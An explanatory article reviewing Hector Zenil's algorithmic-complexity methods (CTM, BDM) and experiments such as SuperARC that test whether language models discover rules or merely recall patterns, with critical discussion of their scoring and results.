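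The January version also claimed that the data-processing inequality does not apply to program search. According to this theorem, if a learner knows about a mechanism only through some data, nothing it computes from the data can contain more information about the mechanism than the data do. The January version argued that a preference for short programs brings in information from outside. But a preference fixed in advance carries no information about which mechanism produced these particular data. The later version withdraws the claim and argues instead that a search can make information in the data usable. For example, the first thousand digits of pi are enough to identify a short rule that generates them, but a learner benefits only if it tries that rule. This is a better argument for program search, and it is consistent with the inequality.

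### Estimating complexity by running programs

Zenil's alternative is to search small programs directly. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which he developed with Jean-Paul Delahaye and others, typically does this using Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules.

1. Choose a class of machines, such as all those with n internal states and two symbols.
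2. Run each machine on a blank tape until it halts or reaches a time limit.
3. For each string s, calculate D(s), the share of the halting machines that produce it.
4. Set CTM(s) = −log2 D(s).

All the machines in the class have tables of the same size, so each counts equally. The last step applies the coding theorem, with the measured frequency D(s) in place of the algorithmic probability m(s).

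In the smallest case, the machine has one state, so its table needs one rule for reading a 0, which is also the blank symbol, and one for reading a 1. Each rule has six options: write 0 or 1 and move left, write 0 or 1 and move right, or write 0 or 1 and halt. This gives 36 machines. In 24 of them, the rule for a blank cell includes a move, so the machine reaches another blank cell, applies the same rule and never stops. Of the other 12, six print 0 and six print 1, so each string has a frequency of one half and a CTM value of 1 bit.

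Larger classes of machines produce longer strings, and regular strings tend to come from more machines than irregular ones. The number of machines with n states is (4n + 2)^(2n), which is 10,000 for two states, 11 billion for four, about 27 trillion for five and 95 quadrillion for six. Exhaustive tables therefore stop at strings of about a dozen bits.

The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends these tables to longer objects. It cuts an object x into blocks, looks up each distinct block x_i, and adds a small charge for the number of times m_i that it occurs:

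BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(x_i) + log2 m_i].

Suppose a string of 108 bits consists of eight copies of a 12-bit block A and one copy of another block, B. If CTM estimates the complexity of A at 8 bits and B at 11 bits, the BDM total is 8 + log2 8 + 11 + log2 1 = 22 bits. Counting every copy of A in full would have given 75. The repetition adds only three bits because a program needs little extra code to repeat something it has already produced. The formula doesn't record where B occurs, so nobody could rebuild the string from these terms. BDM estimates complexity but doesn't compress data.

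Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case BDM converges to the Shannon entropy rate. The title of the 2018 paper that introduced it already describes a "Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations of Algorithmic Complexity". The digits of pi show how serious this limitation is. A million binary digits of pi contain about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits, but only 4,096 different blocks are possible. As far as anyone has counted, each occurs about twenty times, as it would in a million coin tosses. BDM therefore gives pi and the coin tosses nearly the same value, although only pi has a short program. That program describes the whole sequence, while BDM looks for programs block by block, so Zenil's own practical measure misses the example that best separates algorithmic from statistical compression.

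The complaint about restricted languages also applies to CTM at any finite stage, since a table built from five-state machines covers only a tiny part of the space of programs. Zenil and colleagues answer that researchers can keep raising the limits on program length and running time, and that the estimates then have a defined target, algorithmic probability. Improving a statistical compressor doesn't by itself give it that target. This is a theoretical advantage, but the growth in the number of machines makes it computationally demanding to use. Zenil and colleagues also list ways a program search can fail: the chosen language may have no short description of the mechanism, the right program may exceed the limits, several programs may fit the data, or the search may miss the right one or test it badly. They therefore propose using neural networks to suggest candidate programs and independent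 evidence to decide between them.

### Training on a model's own output

The cross-entropy identity also supports Zenil's claim about self-improvement. If a model with distribution Q generates all the training data for its successor R, the loss is H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖R), which is lowest when R equals Q. With finite samples, R can be worse than Q because rare outputs disappear. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples, diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With N = 1,000, about 37% of the original diversity remains after a thousand generations. The January version concluded that every generation needs a share of real data that never falls towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now give a counterexample in which the share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sample size grows as 4, 9, 16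 and so on, and the model still converges on the true distribution. They maintain that improvement requires a check that doesn't merely repeat the model's own judgement, such as an experiment or a proof checker. A system that runs its own experiments can meet this condition without human help.

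## What the experiments show

The cross-entropy argument is about a loss function and doesn't show what trained networks do. Zenil's group has tried to find out by asking models to write programs and examining their predictions.

### SuperARC

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues gave 28 language models 100 short binary sequences and asked them for a formula that reproduces each one. Zenil is the senior author of the study, which appeared in Nature Communications.

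The researchers sort correct answers into three classes. A print answer repeats the sequence as given. An ordinal answer lists the positions of the 1s, for example "a 1 in places 3 and 8". The last class contains every other correct formula, such as one that repeats 01 six times, and the researchers value it most because it suggests that the model has found a pattern. The score is

φ = δ1ρ1 + δ2ρ2/10 + δ3ρ3/100,

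where ρ1 is the share of all answers that are other formulas, ρ2 the share that are ordinal and ρ3 the share that are prints. Each δ is an average compression factor between 0 and 1 for its class. To calculate it, the researchers divide the complexity of the sequence by the complexity of the formula, using BDM estimates rescaled for size. They then apply the hyperbolic tangent, a function that keeps the result below 1.

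ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced all 100 sequences with ordinal answers, and its compression factor was 0.419. Its score is therefore 0.419 × 1/10 = 0.042, the highest of any language model.

| System | Correct answers | Class of correct answers | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% (assigned) | other formulas | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100% | ordinal | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81% | ordinal | 0.033 |
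| Claude 3.5 | 20% | 14% ordinal, 6% other formulas | 0.033 |
| Gemini (early version) | 100% | print | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | none | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 models, including most of the newest, gave no correct answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models retrieve formulas for sequences they saw in training, and that newer versions have become worse at algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities.

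The score of 1.000 for CTM/BDM is not a result in the same sense as the others, because the article says that the method "would achieve" perfect scores "by design". The same row of the table also credits AIXI, which nobody can run. BDM supplies the complexity estimates in the formula for φ, so the group's own method helps determine the scores on which it ranks first. The researchers reply that their conclusions rest on broad patterns of failure and that BDM is most accurate on short sequences, but the choice of reference machine also matters most for short sequences.

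The compression factors don't explain the ranking either. A print answer has a factor of 0.762, the hyperbolic tangent of 1, because the formula and the sequence count as equally complex. ChatGPT-4.5's factor of 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so relative to their size, its formulas were more than twice as complex as the sequences. It still scored five times as high as the early Gemini, which printed everything, because the researchers gave ordinal answers ten times the weight of prints. For a similar reason, Claude 3.5 matched Claude 3.7's score with a quarter as many correct answers.

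Printing may have been the best answer for some of the sequences. The study's binary sequences were either "climbers", which have a simple structure, or random. A random string has no program much shorter than itself, so an ideal algorithmic compressor would print it, but SuperARC would give that answer a hundredth of the weight it gives a formula. The article says that algorithmic methods can predict a sequence accurately whatever its complexity, which cannot be true of random sequences.

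The prompts may not have made it clear that the answer should be short. The researchers used the simplest prompt they could, without examples, to avoid giving hints. In a related test, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages from a prompt for code "to produce the sequence". That prompt did not mention length, so a print statement would satisfy it.

According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a press release about an earlier version of the work, models generally failed to get beyond trivial "print" solutions. The newest models, which score zero in the published table, don't manage even that, although copying a short string is easy for them. A model that looks for a formula and gets it wrong scores lower than one that copies, so the decline may reflect a change in how models respond to a vague request rather than a loss of ability.

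The researchers also tested 90 integer sequences, on which the models did better. They left these out of the main ranking because they thought the models were recalling familiar sequences and their formulas. That is plausible for the Fibonacci numbers or the primes, and in their other tests accuracy fell as integer sequences became more complex. But the better scores don't show which answers came from memory. The researchers could have separated recall from discovery by testing new integer sequences generated by unpublished rules. Without them, the study leaves out the category in which its claim was most likely to fail. The scores changed little when the researchers resampled the 100 binary sequences, but resampling cannot correct for the prompt, the class weights or the choice of binary data.

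### Asking explicitly for the shortest program

The KoLMogorov Test, a benchmark Meta researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, avoids several of these problems. The model's task is to write the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The score depends on how well the program compresses the data, so a model gains nothing by writing one that just prints the sequence. The sequences come from audio, text, DNA and randomly generated programs.

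The results partly support Zenil. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, leading models of 2024, performed poorly on both natural and synthetic data. The researchers then trained much smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the outputs of random programs. These models beat the best prompted models by more than 40% on new data of the same kind, but the gains carried over poorly to real recordings and text. Longer training helped with short sequences, but every model did badly on long ones. Letting the models see the results of running their code helped only modestly.

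A network can therefore learn to write programs that compress a family of data it has trained on, which is more than retrieval. The network tested had not learned a general method for finding such programs. The tested models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Reading the rule from the predictions

A model might use a rule to predict a sequence without being able to state the rule. Zenil and two colleagues looked for this in 26 open-weight models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The measurements come from their companion study.

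The experiments used a class of 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, chosen so that the ideal predictor could be calculated. Some programs repeat a single digit or a pattern of up to five digits, and others choose each digit from the previous one or two. The shortest programs take 3.58 bits to describe and the longest take 20.43. A predictor that weights programs by length therefore gives each of the shortest about 117,000 times the weight of each of the longest.

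The researchers compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple statistical method that predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. Suppose a mixture M gives the KT code a weight of 0.1 and divides the rest among the programs. M then assigns every sequence x at least a tenth of the probability that KT does, so

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 KT(x) + log2 10.

The mixture never needs more than 3.32 bits beyond what the KT code needs, however long the sequence. All 26 models exceeded that gap on their worst 24-digit sequences, by which measure the smallest gap was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128. Guessing evenly among the three digits would take 38 bits for the whole sequence, only slightly more than the median gap.

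These are poor predictions, but exceeding the 3.32-bit limit doesn't show that a model is unlike Solomonoff induction. The limit comes from the chosen weight of 0.1, and with a weight of 0.01 it would be 6.64 bits. Solomonoff's own mixture gives the KT code a weight that depends on the length of a program for it. If that program took 50 bits, the guarantee would allow a gap of about 50 bits. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could have a guarantee with a larger constant.

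A better test is whether the gap stops growing, which the researchers checked by extending the sequences to 256 digits for some of the models. For the three closest to the limit, the gap settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The gap kept growing for three others, which is evidence against a Solomonoff-style guarantee in those models, though 256 digits cannot show what happens in the long run.

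Besides the three digits, a language model gives some probability to spaces, letters and punctuation. The researchers discarded this and rescaled the probabilities of the digits to add up to 1. In one model they discarded as much as 83% of the probability, and the three models whose gap settled were the ones that put the most probability on other tokens. Their good performance may therefore partly reflect the rescaling.

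Formatting also affected the scores. A model scores 0 if its losses follow program length as the ideal mixture's do, and 1 if they do not depend on it, like the KT code's. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 2.47, but −1.74 with a space after each digit. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they cannot establish any effect of model size on this measure.

They also tested whether each model's predictions could come from any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs, and rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. This result has little bearing on the dispute, because Solomonoff induction would fail the same test. The 177,591 programs are all very simple, while Solomonoff induction uses all programs and so gives some probability to sequences that the simple ones can't produce.

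### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran a broader test that included proprietary models such as GPT-5.6. They defined a machine with five instructions and enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. In the main task, a model sees examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, one at a time, and predicts the output for a new input. Because the researchers had every program, they could calculate exactly what a learner that favoured short programs should predict.

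After eight examples, the best models answered 92% of the questions correctly, and the average was 62%. The ideal learner needed at most five examples to get everything right. Some of the tasks are easy, and 41% of the models' wrong answers copied an output they had already seen, which fits Zenil's description of pattern matching. But a score of 92% on hidden programs is hard to reconcile with SuperARC's conclusion that models only retrieve what they have seen.

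The researchers could read the probabilities of 46 models. For 45 of them, these were further from the ideal learner's probabilities than those of a reference that chose at random between 0, 1 and stopping. GPT-5.6 was one of the 45, although it answered 86% of the questions correctly. Across the models, accuracy was unrelated to closeness to the ideal probabilities.

Ozelim and Zenil caution that a model with different expectations isn't necessarily reasoning badly, since nobody told the models about the machine or its preference for short programs. In the part of the test where models continued a partly revealed output, 89% of the disagreement was about when the output would end. Where the supposedly ideal learner was at least 50% sure of an ending, the output ended only 20% of the time. The models had put the chance at 24%. The learner was no longer ideal for these tasks because the researchers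 had selected them partly by output length. When the researchers scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than the random reference.

These probabilities are a poor test of whether a model has found the rule if it can find the right answer without matching them. The models' tendency to lose correct answers is more damaging to the view that language models are approximately Bayesian. As they saw more examples, they lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, whereas the ideal learner lost one for every nine and always recovered. A Bayesian learner with different expectations might change its answer more often while several rules still fit, but in 24% of the cases where a model had found the right answer at some point, it was wrong again at the end.

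### Does searching for programs work better?

Zenil and colleagues compared program search with statistical prediction using 48 hidden rules. The rules came from a class of 11,250 that included repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier bits. Each method was given the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64.

| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
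| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |
| KT predictor using the last eight bits | 57.1% | 6 of 48 |
| Programs weighted by length | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Rules weighted by BDM | 64.3% | 13 of 48 |
| Rules weighted by pyCDM, another complexity estimate | 71.7% | 18 of 48 |
| All matching rules weighted equally | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |

Program search beat the transformer, but the comparison was very uneven. The search methods started with a list of rules that contained the right one. The transformer, a tiny two-layer network, started from random weights and trained only on the 16 bits. The researchers say they don't intend the transformer as a stand-in for a frontier model.

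The comparison between the search methods is more informative, and its results are evidence against Zenil's position. Averaging all the rules that fit the data, with no preference for simple ones, gave better predictions than weighting programs by length. The length-weighted method also recovered one rule fewer than the purely statistical KT predictor, and its predictions were so overconfident that their log-loss was worse than that of 50/50 guessing. The two other complexity estimates recovered more rules exactly, so a preference for simplicity had some value.

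One reason may be the choice of targets. The researchers picked ambiguous rules and took the same number from each of four families, so short rules were not especially common among the targets. A preference for short programs helps most when short programs generate more of the data. The experiment supports having the right hypotheses available more than ranking them by length, but it doesn't refute Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

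Another experiment used the same rules to test self-improvement. Each system started with eight true bits and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. A system that generated the extra bits itself predicted 53.8% of the sequence correctly at the end, about as well as at the start. A system given true bits from random positions reached 99.0%, and one that chose which positions to check reached 100%. Picking out one rule from 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information. The systems that received new true bits ended with 22, while the one that generated its own still had only eight, so the result mainly illustrates the value of new evidence.

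### New mathematics and the definition of a language model

SuperARC's strongest claim is that language models cannot go beyond what they have seen. Zenil repeated it in a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), saying that models patch together familiar things and can do nothing new when these run out. The same article describes a counterexample, in which Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it. The problem was one of many decades-old problems that AI solved within a few months.

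A model can't retrieve the solution to an open problem from its training data. It may have combined known techniques to find the solution, as human mathematicians also do. ChatGPT's proof therefore shows that a low score on SuperARC is no evidence of a general inability to produce something new. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would do well on SuperARC, since finding a proof and finding a formula for a binary string are different tasks.

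Zenil answers that the systems behind these results "are no longer LLMs on their own", because developers have connected them to symbolic tools. He and his colleagues made the same exemption for Fable and Astra. Tools such as code execution and proof checkers do add something that next-token training lacks, and if they account for the new results, Zenil was right about what LLMs were missing.

However, his group applies the exemption inconsistently, which makes the thesis even harder to test. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat ChatGPT-5.2's score of zero as evidence about language models, and Ozelim and Zenil include Claude Fable 5 in their panel of language models.

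Researchers could fix this by deciding in advance which systems count, then giving the same network new problems with and without its tools. If it succeeded only with them, Zenil's explanation would gain support. Success without tools would be harder for him to explain, although his definition allows a network to build and test explicit models internally. Zenil and colleagues also suggest testing a learner on a series of environments that look different but share underlying rules. They expect a system that only matches distributions to relearn much of each environment, while a system that finds the rules should improve from one environment to the next.

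Zenil told Nautilus that researchers who expect general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data were closer to the truth than he had first thought. He also said that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning. He would not call this higher-level reasoning, and he still thinks that further progress requires better compression.
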